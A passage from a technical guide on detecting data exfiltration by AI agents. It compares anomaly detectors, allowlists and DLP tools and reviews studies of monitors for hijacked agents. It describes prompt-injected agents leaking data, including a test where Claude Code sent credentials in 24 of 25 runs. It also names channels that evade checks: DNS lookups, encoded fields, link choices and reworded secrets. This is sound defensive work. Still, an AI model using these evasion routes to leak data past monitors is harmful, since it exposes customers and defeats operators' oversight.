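This may not be enough to trigger an alert. A single harmless training comment longer than roughly 1,150 characters, or about 3.3 standard deviations above the mean, would raise the threshold above 1. With the lognormal sizes used earlier to compare length rules, about six in 1,000 comments would be that long. The detector would then miss the encoded comment, even though it scored as extremely unusual on the character test. An operator can avoid this by giving each model its own threshold, but this would cause more false alarms.

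In Kruegel and Vigna's data from Google, the grammar rejected 15,738 values and the list test rejected 7,265, but the combined scores produced only 206 alerts. The weighted sum seems to have kept false alarms low largely by ignoring rejections from single models.

### Results on web attacks

Kruegel and Vigna tested the detector on three sets of web server logs. They assumed that the logs contained no successful attacks, so they counted every alert as false:

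| Source | Period | Requests analysed | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1 hour | 490,704 | 0.042% |
| University of California, Santa Barbara | 297 days | 4,617 | 0.065% |
| Technical University, Vienna | 80 days | 713,500 | 0.021% |

Nearly half of Google's false alarms came from the search box, where people had pasted whole web addresses or used characters from an incompatible character set. Free text in the search box probably also explains why the grammar rejected about 1% of values at Google but only 0.013% in Vienna.

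To measure detection, the researchers inserted eleven published exploits into the Vienna log. They also added the Code Red worm, for which they had to install a different web server and create training data by hand. The detector caught all twelve, with thresholds that the researchers had fixed beforehand. Different models were effective against different kinds of attack:

| Attack | Number | Effective models |
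|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow, which sends more data than a program has room for | 1, and the worm | Length, characters, grammar |
| Cross-site scripting, which plants a script in a web page | 4 | Length, characters, grammar |
| Directory traversal, which uses dots and slashes to reach other folders | 3 | Characters, grammar |
| Input validation, which sends a value the program fails to check | 3 | List of permitted values |

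The tests for the set and order of fields also helped. According to Kruegel and Vigna, at least one of the two flagged an anomaly in eight of the eleven cases, although their breakdown includes four directory traversal attacks and they describe only three.

The 2005 version of the detector added three models of request sequences, which cover how often a client calls a program, the delays between calls and the order in which it calls different programs. These could help detect an agent that looks up many customer records and then writes to a ticket. But the researchers inserted only single attacks, so the experiment couldn't show whether the sequence models detect anything.

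As with Robertson and colleagues' results, these detection rates would have to be measured again for exfiltration, because all the attacks were inbound. The tests for field set and order lose the most effectiveness, because they caught requests that attackers had written by hand without copying the website's own forms. When a hijacked support agent calls the ticket tool, the tool's software builds the request with the usual fields in the usual order. These tests remain useful against scripts and compromised tools that build their own requests.

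### Why each field needs its own profile

PAYL, another early detector, models the bytes of a whole network packet instead of separate fields. Bolzoni, Etalle and colleagues describe its method in *POSEIDON*. For each combination of destination address, port and packet length, PAYL stores the average and standard deviation of the frequency of each of the 256 possible byte values. It then measures how far a new packet's frequencies are from the averages, giving less weight to bytes whose frequencies normally vary a lot. To save memory, it merges similar profiles of neighbouring lengths.

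*Machine learning-assisted virtual patching of web applications* (Betarte, Giménez and colleagues, 2018) reports that PAYL detected 100% of the attacks in web traffic from the DARPA dataset, a simulated network from 1999. Bolzoni and colleagues read a rate of 89% from the graphs in the original PAYL paper and measured 90% when they repeated the experiment. But when Betarte and colleagues applied the same kind of analysis to CSIC2010, a set of requests to a small online shop, it found only 40% of the anomalous requests.

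They attribute the difference partly to the DARPA data, which contains only four web attacks and none of the kinds that are common today. They also note that each field of a web request has its own typical characters, which a packet-level profile mixes together. In the support agent's traffic, for example, a 40-character password in the status field would only slightly change the character counts of a 620-byte body, but it would completely change those of the status field.

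Betarte and colleagues therefore built a separate profile for each field. Their detector measures the frequency of character sequences up to a chosen length and flags fields it has never seen. With single characters alone, it found 93.0% of the anomalous requests in CSIC2010 and flagged 0.1% of the normal ones. With sequences of up to three characters, it found 96.1% and flagged 0.5%. With sequences of up to five, it found 97.5% but flagged 9.1%, because many harmless values contained long sequences that were missing from the training data.

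The rise from 40% to 93.0% is good evidence for modelling each field separately, but the separate profiles may not explain all of it, because the new detector also used the length of each field and the researchers tuned its settings field by field. On real traffic from a university website, the single-character version found 95.9% of attacks but flagged 6.1% of normal requests. At that rate, it would flag about 120 of the support agent's 2,000 daily updates.

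The researchers also found a way to reduce false alarms in fields with varied text. For names, cities and addresses, they took the expected frequencies of unfamiliar sequences from Spanish Wikipedia articles. An operator could do something similar for ticket comments using old tickets written by human staff. The detector would then be less likely to flag ordinary words the agent hasn't used before, but also less likely to flag stolen text in the same language.

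### Request embeddings

A newer approach uses a language model to turn each request into an embedding, a long list of numbers chosen so that similar texts have similar lists. In *HTTP2vec*, Gniewkowski, Maciejewski and colleagues (2021) trained a small language model to predict hidden tokens in normal web requests, hiding 15% of them. They then converted each line of a request into a list of 3,072 numbers and averaged the lists. These embeddings can capture context that character counts miss, such as whether a slash is part of a date or a file path.

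On CSIC2010, the best version found 90% of anomalous requests while flagging 0.3% of normal ones, and 99% while flagging 4.2%. On traffic from a Polish map website, finding 99% meant flagging about 15% of normal requests. The researchers attribute this to the scanning tool that produced their attacks, which also sent many legitimate requests. On a third dataset, the detector was almost perfect.

However, the near-perfect result came from a flaw in the data. Gniewkowski and colleagues checked which parts of a request influenced the detector and found that almost every attack had nearly the same two header lines. In CSIC2010, every anomalous request ended with a different line break from the normal ones. A detector can score highly on such data by recognising the program that generated the attacks. Other detectors tested on CSIC2010 may have benefited from the same line break.

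The experiment also relied on labelled anomalies. The language model learned from normal requests only, but a second program then learned to separate normal from anomalous embeddings using labelled examples of both. An operator with no examples of exfiltration would instead have to measure the distance from a new request to the nearest normal ones. Gniewkowski and colleagues suggest that this might work but leave it for future research. If the support agent wrote a comment containing another customer's refund details, it would probably be very close to the normal comments, since it would have the same subject and style.

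### Detectors tested on agent tool calls

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) describes a detector for agents that use the Model Context Protocol. The detector reads a whole session after it ends and classifies it as normal or attacked. One version used only metadata: the tool's name, a hash of the arguments and the length of the reply. Another used embeddings of the arguments and replies.

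The study measures performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked session gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5. The metadata version reached 0.64, while the versions with embeddings reached about 0.89 to 0.92 using neural networks and 0.975 using decision trees. Zavrak concludes that attacks mostly change the content of tool calls and leave the metadata as it was. The metadata included neither the length of the arguments nor their field names, so this result doesn't rule out tests based on size and structure.

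The high scores also call for some caution. The normal sessions came from eight language models, but all the attacks in the main dataset targeted a single model, so the detector may have learned to recognise that model's style. The attacks altered the inputs or outputs of tools, which isn't the same as leaking data. The embeddings also covered only the first 512 characters of each text. The support agent's comments average 553 characters, so a password at the end of a comment that long would be cut off.

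How researchers split their data into training and test sets can affect results as much as the detector does. When Zavrak let the same tasks appear in both sets, the metadata version's AUROC rose from 0.640 to 0.898 because the detector had learned which tools belonged to which task. An operator who tests a structure model on the same types of ticket it was trained on may get a similarly inflated score.

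In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested detectors on unfamiliar traffic. They trained several detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 synthetic agent sessions, and tested them on AgentDojo, which has recorded runs of agents that had to resist hidden instructions. None did better than guessing, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. One type of detector reached 0.996 when it was both trained and tested on AgentDojo data. Within each collection, surface features such as fixed attack phrases were enough to separate attacks from normal sessions, but these features didn't carry over to the other collection.

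Even a new tool can make a detector less reliable. Abbasi and colleagues measured the share of tool calls in the test data that used a tool from the detector's training data. When this share fell below about half, the detectors that had performed best became the worst, because unfamiliar tools produced inputs not covered in training. Randomly hiding tool names during training largely removed this reversal. When the support agent gets a new tool, it is safer to rely on the declared schema until the learned models have been trained on enough of the tool's traffic.

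One detector that did transfer is AlignmentCheck, a released monitor that prompts a language model with the user's request and the agent's actions so far to judge whether the latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. It wasn't trained on either collection and reached 0.930 on AgentDojo, but with the open model that Abbasi and colleagues used, most of its alerts would be false if attacks were rare. Unlike a schema or character count, it can assess whether an action makes sense for the task. But it may still miss a leak inside an action the user did ask for, such as an extra sentence in a ticket update.

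### Free text and encoded files

Structure tests work best on fields with few legitimate values, but most of a ticket update is a free-text comment. A schema can limit the comment's length but cannot check its meaning. It is impossible to list every permitted comment, and a grammar inferred from a thousand varied comments will either allow nearly any text or reject many harmless new sentences.

The character test can still detect a comment that is mostly encoded data, but not a plain sentence such as "The previous customer, Anna Berg, lives at 14 Mill Lane", which has the same kinds of characters as any other comment. Scoring each unbroken run of characters separately would make a password easier to find, but order numbers, tracking codes and web links are also long, irregular strings. The operator would have to recognise and exclude those formats first.

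In file uploads, harmless data already looks random. A tool that sends a scanned invoice as Base64 fills the field with an almost even spread of characters, since common image and document formats are compressed. An encrypted archive of customer records looks much the same. Betarte and colleagues ran into a similar limit with a public dataset that used random strings in place of the original addresses, field names and values to protect privacy. Their sequence profiles were useless there because the normal traffic had no pattern to learn. They also recommend leaving passwords and encrypted fields out of the profiles.

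Decoding the file before checking it helps somewhat. The proxy can then confirm that a supposed PDF is valid and compare its hash with those of the files the agent was meant to send. A match shows that the file is an exact copy, but not that it is going to the right customer. If the agent creates a new document for each job, the proxy has no known hash to compare it with, and a valid PDF can contain any text.

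Reducing the amount of free text the agent can send is more effective. For example, the ticket tool could offer a fixed set of outcomes, such as "duplicate charge refunded", with separate fields for the amount and date, and the ticket service could write the sentence the customer reads. The agent would then need the comment field only for unusual cases, and an operator could set a much lower length limit or ask a person to approve those updates. This makes the agent less flexible, so it suits routine work such as refunds better than open-ended complaints.

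## Flagging requests by destination

A ticket update of ordinary length with the usual three fields passes the size and structure tests wherever the agent sends it. An operator can check the destination with an allowlist or an anomaly test. With an allowlist, the proxy forwards requests to listed destinations and blocks all others. An anomaly test flags a destination that this agent, or any comparable agent, has seldom or never contacted.

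An allowlist can stop data before it leaves, but it treats every listed destination alike. Suppose a company's agents share a list of 40 approved hosts, and the support agent uses only three of them. If that agent sends data to one of the other 37, the allowlist permits the request, but the rarity test flags it. The rarity test is poorly suited to blocking requests, because an agent's first contact with a new service is often harmless.

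### Building the allowlist from observed traffic

The log-only run that produces the baseline also gives the operator a first list of hosts to review. *Egress Control for AI Agents* recommends sorting these hosts into model services, tool and data services, and package registries (public servers from which programs download software components). Tool services are the most likely route for a leak because they accept free text under the agent's credentials. Each MCP tool server should have its own list, often containing only the service it connects to.

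Some legitimate destinations won't appear in the log. If the agent uses a billing service about once a month at random times, there is a 63% chance that a two-week log doesn't contain it. The proxy then blocks the agent's first request to that service, so the error has to be easy to diagnose. Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup*, the documentation for its hosted agents, describes an error response that names the blocked host.

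The same allowlist entry can match different hosts on different platforms. In Anthropic's hosted agents, the entry "tickets.example" matches only that host. In the firewall for GitHub's Copilot coding agent, it also matches every subdomain, such as "eu.tickets.example". An operator who copies a list from Anthropic to GitHub therefore permits more hosts than before, without getting an error.

Like the profiles, the lists should be separate for each agent. Ben Naim (2026), in *How to Detect AI-Mediated Data Exfiltration in the Cloud*, compares a sales assistant that emails fifty prospects a day with a support agent that emails three escalations.

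### Scoring rarity for one agent and across a fleet

Microsoft documents yes-or-no signals in Sentinel, its security monitoring product. They mark an action as the first by this user in 180 days, uncommon for this user over 10 days, uncommon among the user's peers over 180 days, or the first by anyone in the organisation in 180 days. Analysts can combine signals in one rule. Microsoft also builds baselines for non-human identities. The same signals work for destinations if "action" means sending a request to a particular host.

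A numerical score makes it easier to rank alerts. If the agent used a destination on k of the last n days, a simple score is:

score = −log₂((k + 1) / (n + 2))

The added 1 and 2 keep the score finite when k is zero. The operator can apply the same formula to comparable agents, with k as the number that have used the destination and n as the number of agents, and add the two results. Suppose the company runs ten support agents and has 30 days of records:

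| Destination | Days this agent used it, of 30 | Other support agents that used it, of 9 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket service | 30 | 9 | 0.2 |
| Delivery-tracking service, new this month | 0 | 6 | 5.7 |
| Payroll service, used only by finance agents | 0 | 0 | 8.5 |
| Host that nobody in the company has used | 0 | 0 | 8.5 |

The delivery-tracking service scores lower because six other support agents already use it, which suggests a planned rollout. The payroll service and the unknown host have the same score, so the detector also needs Microsoft's organisation-wide signal to rank the unknown host first. The sum isn't a probability, because agents that share tools don't choose their destinations independently.

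Comparing agents can also hide a leak. If a compromised tool update makes all ten support agents contact a new host on the same morning, the host soon looks normal for the group. If the group's baseline includes only contacts that are at least a week old, all ten agents trigger alerts. A planned rollout would cause the same alerts unless the operator registers the new service beforehand.

### Package registries, redirects and name lookups

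An agent that is allowed to install software can often publish files too. Anthropic's package-manager option allows access to the main registries and to github.com, gitlab.com and bitbucket.org, where anyone can create an account and store files. The preset list in OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, which covers the cloud version of Codex, includes google.com and azure.com as well. The support agent never installs software, so its list should contain none of these hosts.

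The operator of a coding agent can allow access to package registries while preparing the machine and close it before the agent starts. Codex cloud works this way by default. Setup scripts can use the internet and any configured secrets. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the platform then removes the secrets and runs the agent offline. If the agent needs downloads while it works, the operator can restrict it to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests. This blocks ordinary uploads, but an agent can still put a password in the URL of a GET request.

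A redirect can take a request from an approved host to an unapproved one. The first server replies with a new address, and if it uses HTTP redirect code 307 or 308, the agent's software sends the same body again to that address. The proxy should therefore check each redirected request as a new one and log which host issued the redirect, so that an analyst can see how the agent reached an unfamiliar server.

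Even if a connection is blocked, the name lookup that precedes it can leak data. To find a server's network address, a computer sends the server's name to the domain name system (DNS), which forwards it to a server run by the domain's owner. An attacker who owns the domain therefore receives any data the agent puts in the name. A name can have up to 253 characters, so a 40-character password fits into one lookup, and the 300 customer records would take about 200 lookups.

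The usual remedy is to stop the agent's machine from looking up host names itself. The machine instead passes each name to the proxy, which checks it against the allowlist before looking it up. Pluto Security, a vendor that tested Anthropic's hosted agents, found that the agents' sandbox has no direct DNS. Where direct lookups remain possible, a long series of lookups under one domain, with no name repeated, is a strong warning sign.

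An approved name can also start pointing to a different machine. OpenAI's network proxy for Codex blocks names that resolve to private addresses, even if they match the allowlist. OpenAI describes this check as best-effort and advises operators who expect hostile DNS to enforce controls at a lower network layer too.

### Identifying the account that receives the data

Many customers share the same host on a cloud service, so approving the host also approves sending data to strangers' accounts on it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes this weakness in Claude Cowork, an agent that works with files in a folder the user selects. An outside party had reported the weakness. Cowork's proxy had to permit Anthropic's API because the product can't run without it, so an agent following hidden instructions could upload the user's files to someone else's Anthropic account.

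The proxy checked the host name but should also have checked the API key, which didn't belong to the user's session. Anthropic added another proxy that forwards requests to its API only if they carry the session's own token. It also blocks headers that could make the server fetch data from elsewhere. This second proxy runs beside the agent because Anthropic's servers can't tell a Cowork request from any other customer's. Anthropic now treats an allowlist entry as a "capability grant" covering every function the agent can reach through that host.

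The Decoder reported that a researcher had disclosed what appears to be the same flaw in Claude's chat product before Cowork existed. Checking each approved host before launch for functions that store or forward data might have caught the flaw.

The receiving account can appear in several parts of a request:

| Part | Example | What the proxy should record |
|---|---|---|
| Header | API key or access token | A keyed hash, and the account that owns the key |
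| Host name | acme.files.example | The full name, including the customer's part |
| Path | /workspaces/4471/upload | The workspace or repository |
| Address parameters | A signed upload link | The key identifier in the link |
| Body | An email address or storage bucket | The recipient |

Access tokens that expire every hour make this harder, because each new token has a new hash. The operator can look up the token's owner in the login system, or avoid the problem by keeping the real credential out of the agent's reach. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* describes a proxy for Claude Code that keeps the real GitHub credential from the agent. The agent's machine holds a limited credential, which the proxy verifies and replaces with the user's actual token. The proxy also restricts API requests to the repositories attached to the session, and lets the agent upload code changes only to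 the current branch.

With an email tool, the recipient matters more than the host, and a proxy that reads the request can check both. Ben Naim, who works for a vendor of agent monitoring, gives the hypothetical example of a hijacked support agent that emails a summary of 2,400 customer records. He argues that tools that watch destinations can't detect this because the email service is approved, which is true of tools that check only the host name. A new address is weak evidence by itself, since new customers write to a support team every day. Checking whether the address belongs to the customer in the current job is a much better test.

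### Two ordinary-looking requests from the support agent

Suppose the support agent replaces its usual comment with five customer records. The request body is 620 bytes long and has the normal ticket_id, status and comment fields, so it passes both the size test and the schema check.

The agent first tries to send this body to notes.example, a host that no agent in the company has used. With an allowlist, the proxy blocks the request before the records leave. If the proxy is still in log-only mode, the host's score of 8.5 and the organisation-wide signal raise an alert, but only after the records have left. An analyst would check whether someone had recently changed the ticket tool's configuration, and whether the same job had read a message or document containing the new address.

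The agent then sends the body to the usual path on tickets.example, but with a key for an unknown account. The allowlist permits the host, and the rarity score is only 0.2. Only the account check can distinguish this request from the day's other 2,000 updates.

Blocking is justified here because the company knows which keys it has issued. False alarms occur mainly when the operator replaces the agent's key without registering the replacement. The proxy then rejects every update until someone registers the new key.

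A request to the correct account can still leak data, because customers can read comments on their own tickets. The proxy should compare the ticket number in the request with the one assigned to the job. This catches an update to another customer's ticket, but it misses stolen records added to the assigned ticket when that ticket's customer sent the malicious message.

### Destination controls on agent platforms

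Most platforms control destinations by host name, but they start from very different defaults:

| Platform | Default while the agent works | What a rule can specify |
|---|---|---|
| Codex cloud | No internet access | Host and request method |
| Anthropic's hosted agents | Unrestricted if created through the API, limited if created in Claude Studio | Host |
| Claude Code cloud sessions | Registries, code hosts and cloud services | Host |
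| GitHub Copilot cloud agent | GitHub's own hosts and a recommended list | Host or path |

Anthropic's *Cloud sandbox reference* describes the split default for the company's hosted agents. Anthropic advises using limited networking unless the agent must reach sites that nobody can list in advance, but an operator who creates agents through the API has to change the default setting to follow that advice.

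The lists also have exceptions. GitHub's firewall doesn't cover MCP servers, and Claude Code's connectors to outside tools send their traffic through Anthropic's servers instead of the session's network. Pluto Security found that even limited networking allowed six hosts that the customer hadn't configured, including an outside error-reporting service. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, warns that Cowork's web search and page fetching bypass Cowork's network controls.

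In Anthropic's hosted agents, limited networking applies the list of allowed hosts to web search and page fetching as well as to scripts in the sandbox. Adding a site so that the agent can read it therefore also lets those scripts connect to it, and they may be able to post data there.

When GitHub's firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to the proposed code change, listing the address and the command that made the request. StepSecurity sells anomaly detection that runs alongside this firewall and flags unusual behaviour that the firewall's rules allow.

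Google Cloud checks who owns the destination rather than its host name. Its preview detectors raise a high-severity alert when an agent copies company data to a table or storage bucket outside the organisation, or exports a database to a publicly readable bucket that the company owns.

### Default-deny and open browsing for web research

Blocking every unlisted host suits a support agent that needs only a few known services. An agent that researches the web may need sites that nobody can predict. Flagging sites that are new to the agent can't replace the list, because an agent that visits 200 sites a day, half of them new, would trigger 100 alerts a day.

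Open browsing is dangerous if the agent also holds secrets. In an Anthropic security exercise, an employee fell for a phishing email and gave Claude Code a prompt that included an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 repetitions of that one prompt, a result that doesn't measure how often such attacks succeed in general. Because the instruction came from the user, a safeguard that looks for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to detect. A block on unlisted hosts would have stopped the request regardless of who gave the instruction.

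Anthropic accepts unrestricted networking for agents that can't work from a list of allowed destinations, but advises operators to keep sensitive files out of the sandbox and provide only the credentials that the task needs. As a compromise, web search in OpenAI's Codex returns results from a stored index by default instead of fetching live pages. This reduces exposure to hostile pages, but the results are older.

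If the agent needs live pages, the proxy can permit only GET requests to addresses that appeared in search results or on pages the agent has already read. The agent then can't put a password into an address it makes up. It can still leak data through its choice of links, but slowly. Each choice among 64 links conveys 6 bits, so a password of 40 Base64 characters would take 40 clicks. The restriction also breaks search forms and other pages where the agent has to build an address, so some research tasks will fail.

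A company that needs both web research and customer support is safer using a separate agent for each. The research agent can browse openly without access to customer records, and pass its findings as text to a support agent with a strict allowlist. The findings may contain hidden instructions, but the support agent still can't contact an attacker's server. The research agent can leak anything in the question it receives, so the question should leave out customers' names and order details.

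## How the method differs from searching for known sensitive content

The size, structure and destination tests don't depend on whether the data in a request is confidential, so the support agent could write a customer's full card number into an ordinary ticket comment and pass all three. Signature-based DLP covers this gap by searching each request for content that the operator has described in advance. Microsoft's *Learn about sensitive information types* lists three ways to identify such content: users mark it by hand, software recognises patterns, or a machine-learning model classifies it.

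### Card numbers and the Luhn test

Microsoft's *Credit card number* describes the card rule in the company's DLP product, Purview. The rule looks for 14 to 19 digits that pass the Luhn test, a calculation that detects mistyped numbers. Starting from the right, the software doubles every second digit and subtracts 9 from any result above 9. It then adds up all the digits, and the number passes if the total is a multiple of ten. For example:

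```
Digits          4 0 1 2   8 8 8 8   8 8 8 8   1 8 8 1
After doubling  8 0 2 2   7 8 7 8   7 8 7 8   2 8 7 1
```

The second row adds up to 90, so this number passes. But card companies reserve it for testing, and Microsoft's rule ignores reserved numbers. An operator who tries the rule on this number will get no alert and may wrongly conclude that the rule doesn't work.

One in ten random strings of digits also passes the Luhn test. If 200 of the support agent's daily updates quoted a tracking number that looked like a card number, about 20 would pass by chance. Microsoft therefore assigns high confidence only if a related keyword or an expiry date appears within 300 characters. This rule helps less in support tickets, because the keywords include "transaction number" and "reference number". If the tracking number is in the middle of an average comment, any keyword in that comment is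 within 300 characters of it.

### Matching requests against a list of protected values

Exact matching produces fewer false alarms because it looks for particular values instead of a format. Microsoft's *Learn about exact data match based sensitive information types* describes a version that handles tables of up to 100 million rows. The operator uploads salted hashes of the values (fingerprints computed with an added random string), so the service never receives the table. The software first finds a primary value with a recognisable format, such as a social security number, and checks its hash against the uploaded hashes. It then looks nearby for supporting values, such as the person's name or address, which raise confidence in the match.

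The search starts only when it finds a primary value in a fixed format. If the support agent writes in a comment that Anna Berg lives at 14 Mill Lane, the search misses it, because neither the name nor the address has a fixed format. The search also misses new customers until the next refresh, which can be daily. The support agent often has a good reason to write a customer's email address in that customer's own ticket, so the proxy should compare each match with the customer assigned to the job and flag only other people's details.

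Exact matching is especially useful for the agent's own credentials, which the operator already knows and the other tests may miss. If the agent's password is 40 characters long, the proxy can hash each of the 581 overlapping 40-character stretches in a 620-byte body and compare it with the password's hash. Checking all the ticket updates this way takes about 1.2 million hashes a day. This finds the password wherever it appears in the body, but a single hyphen inserted in it would prevent a match. Microsoft's version can ignore differences in case and separators in the fields it protects.

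### Document fingerprints and trained classifiers

For longer texts, DLP software can store a fingerprint that still matches after small edits. One common method hashes every overlapping run of, say, eight words, then measures how many runs a new text shares with the original. A 400-word document has 393 such runs, and changing one word affects at most eight of them, or about 2%. Replacing every fifth word would defeat this method, since it would change every run.

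Microsoft's document fingerprinting works best for forms and templates, whose wording stays the same each time someone fills them in. According to Microsoft's *Implement document fingerprinting*, a template needs at least 256 characters, and the software can't detect sensitive information in password-protected files, image-only files, or files missing some of the form's text. An average ticket comment has fewer than 100 words, so a comment quoting a 5,000-word contract would include at most about 2% of it. Microsoft recommends fingerprinting a small number of high-value documents and allowing partial matches to find modified versions.

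A classifier trained on examples of sensitive and harmless text can recognise a kind of document, such as a contract, without having a copy of the particular document. The operator still has to supply examples of what must not leave. Raz, Putrevu and colleagues (2026) note in *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* that specialised language can evade such classifiers and that models which judge meaning produce more false positives.

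### Canaries

A canary is a marker that the operator plants among real data so that its appearance elsewhere reveals a leak. Some canary documents contact their owner's server when someone opens them. Raz and colleagues point out that this method fails when the document is opened offline or when a service strips out active content, as AI services typically do.

Another approach hides an identifier in the text itself. Existing documents get look-alike spaces, invisible characters, or similar-looking letters from other alphabets. For new fake documents, a language model also encodes the identifier in its choice of words. In tests, every identifier could be recovered after ordinary handling and clean-up of the text. After deliberate attempts to remove the marks, 97% of the identifiers in the fake documents survived, but with a poor combination of marking methods, none did. There were no false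 positives, because a valid identifier requires a cryptographic key and can hardly arise by chance.

In this design, the AI service that receives a document checks it for an identifier, so the service has to cooperate. An operator could run the same check at the egress proxy. The check would work best on copied text, since a summary in the agent's own words would probably not contain the identifier.

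For the support agent, fake customer records are a simpler option. No real customer has the invented email address, so no job requires sending it. If one record in 100 is fake, the chance that 300 records copied at random include at least one fake is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. For five records, the chance is about 5%. An attacker who asks for a particular customer's details will never receive a fake record. The company also has to keep the fake records out of its mailings and sales figures.

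### What each method needs and what an alert can show

Both methods need preparation, but of different kinds:

| | Signature-based DLP | Anomaly detection |
|---|---|---|
| Needed beforehand | Patterns, protected values or example documents | A clean record of normal traffic |
| An alert can identify | The rule and often the person or document | The unusual size, field or destination |
| Encrypted or encoded data | No match unless the software can decode it | An alert if it changes the size, fields or characters enough |
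| Reworded data | Usually no match | No alert if the request is otherwise normal |
| Sensitive data that nobody listed | No match unless it fits a general pattern | An alert if the request is unusual |
| Upkeep | Updates when the protected data changes | Relearning when the agent or its tools change |

When a request matches entries in the customer table, an analyst can identify whose data it contained, which the company may need to know to warn those customers. A size alert shows only that the request body was unusually long.

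The operator also has to know where the sensitive data is. In the survey behind TechTarget's *DLP in the GenAI Era*, 54% of 370 IT and security professionals could see less than half of their organisation's data. Lists and fingerprints can't protect a file that the security team hasn't found. Even known data can be hard to recognise once it has been reworded. Netskope's *Cybersecurity Insiders 2026 Unified Data Security Report* (2026) reports that 9% of organisations can reliably recognise sensitive data after someone has modified it, though Netskope sells data protection and so has an interest in this figure.

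Researchers drew a similar distinction before companies began using language-model agents. *Machine Learning for Detecting Data Exfiltration* (Sabir, Ullah and colleagues, 2020) reviews 92 papers and sorts the detectors into "data-driven" approaches, which examine the content being sent, and "behaviour-driven" ones, which examine how people and systems act. It illustrates the limits of fixed rules with one that blocks any message containing a secret project's name but misses messages that describe the project without naming it.

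The review recommended research into combining the two approaches, and larger and better datasets for testing them. It also called for detectors that keep learning as traffic changes and resist attackers who tamper with their training data.

### Five ticket requests

Suppose the operator's DLP software has a card-number rule and exact matching against the customer table, with email addresses as the primary values. The anomaly detector uses the 1,430-byte size limit, the declared schema for ticket updates, and the support agent's usual hosts and accounts. Five requests would have these outcomes:

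| Request | Signature-based DLP | Size, structure and destination tests |
|---|---|---|
| A normal comment containing a customer's card number | Flagged by the card rule | Missed |
| A comment of 97 customer records, in a 9,800-byte body | Flagged by exact matching | Flagged by size and structure |
| A normal update with three encoded records in an extra field | Missed unless the software decodes the field | Flagged by structure |
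| An ordinary update sent to notes.example | Missed | Flagged by destination |
| A short comment that rewords a confidential fact | Missed | Missed |

The card number adds 16 bytes, less than a tenth of one standard deviation, so the size test can't detect it. The 97 records are far over the size limit and also exceed the schema's 4,000-character limit for a comment. Exact matching also identifies the customers, if the table is up to date.

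In the third request, Base64 turns 300 bytes of records into 400 characters, and the body grows to about 1,040 bytes. The body is still below the size limit, but the schema doesn't allow the extra field. DLP software that decodes Base64 would find the customers' email addresses, unless a script had encrypted the records first. The fourth request is an ordinary note about a refund, so no DLP rule matches it. But it reveals a customer's dealings with the company to a stranger.

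For the fifth request, suppose the company secretly plans to recall a kettle on 3 March. The agent has read the plan and writes, "I'd wait until spring before buying another one of these." Neither method flags the sentence, because it shares no distinctive words or numbers with the plan and goes to the right ticket in a comment of normal length. A trained classifier would have very little text to judge, and the same sentence could be ordinary advice about a coming sale.

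### How well DLP works in practice

Cloud Security Alliance's *DLP in the AI Era* (October 2026) surveyed 433 IT and security professionals. Among those whose organisations had experienced data loss, only 16% said DLP had blocked their most significant incident before the data left. IT Brew's *Is data leak prevention built for AI?* describes this figure as the share of reported detections, which is a different measure. The survey's question probably makes DLP look worse than a count of all incidents would, because people are less likely to remember an incident as their most significant if DLP blocked it before it did much harm.

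The survey also asked about generative AI. It was the most frequently chosen exfiltration risk, but only 29% of respondents could routinely produce a 30-day report of the sensitive data sent to such tools. Mitchell (2026), in *Most DLP tools catch data loss only after exfiltration*, gives further figures that suggest organisations don't always block the channels they fear most:

| Channel | Ranked as the top risk | Strictly blocked |
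|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | 48% | 22% |
| Cloud storage uploads | 41% | 19% |
| Removable media, such as USB drives | 10% | 31% |

One likely reason is that strict blocking interferes with work. Mitchell reports that 71% of respondents had met resistance to DLP enforcement in the past two years, and 54% had softened enforcement in some form. Also, 54% said most alerts were false positives, and 21% linked staff departures to the burden of handling alerts.

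Jazz, a DLP vendor, sponsored and collaborated on the survey. Jazz's description on the Cloud Security Alliance page calls rule-based DLP "broken" and presents its product as the replacement, so unfavourable results for existing tools help Jazz sell that product. The published figures don't compare signature-based DLP with anomaly detection, so they aren't evidence that an operator would do better by switching.

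### Products that consider purpose and origin

Several vendors now sell DLP that takes account of why data is moving or where it came from. Jazz says its software investigates the "context & intent" of a transfer, and Cloudflare says its software analyses AI prompts for "content and intent". Help Net Security's *Bedrock Data enhances AI agent governance with intent-aware DLP* describes a product made for agents. According to Bedrock Data, the product infers the business purpose of the user's task and compares it with the agent's actions throughout the session. It can then alert the security team, mask the sensitive data or block the action. The vendor says it can detect when an agent gathers a name, a date of birth and a diagnosis over several actions, and mask one of them. The announcement gives no detection rate or false positive rate.

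A purpose check could in principle catch the comment about the kettle, because advice on future purchases has nothing to do with a refund. But the support agent takes its tasks from strangers. If a customer asks for a summary of other people's orders, a tool that infers the purpose from the customer's message may treat that summary as the purpose. The operator therefore has to define the permitted purposes separately from the message. The same applies to AlignmentCheck, which also compares an agent's actions with the user's request.

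Gidi Cohen, chief executive of the vendor Bonfy.AI, argues in Help Net Security's *Your AI agents are moving sensitive data. Do you know where?* that long-term baselines don't suit an agent that exists for only 30 seconds. His company's software instead checks whose data a transfer contains, who is acting and where the data is going. His objection is sound for a baseline tied to one running copy of an agent, but weaker for a profile shared by every copy that uses the same tool and endpoint, since 2,000 short-lived support agents can produce the same ticket traffic as one that runs all day.

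Bonfy.AI's software also lets an agent check whether an action is safe before taking it. This may prevent honest mistakes, but an agent following hidden instructions could skip the check.

Checks on origin use data lineage, a record of where data came from and where it moved. *The Great DLP Reset*, from the industry newsletter softwareanalyst, lists a lineage trace among the key components of newer DLP, along with a log of who did what to which data. An operator can build a simple version from the tool-call log. Once a job has read the recall plan, the proxy holds every later ticket comment from that job for approval, whatever its wording. This would catch the kettle comment, but it would also delay harmless comments from the same job. It works best if the agent rarely needs confidential documents, because the proxy would hold comments from every job that reads them.

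### An order for combining the methods

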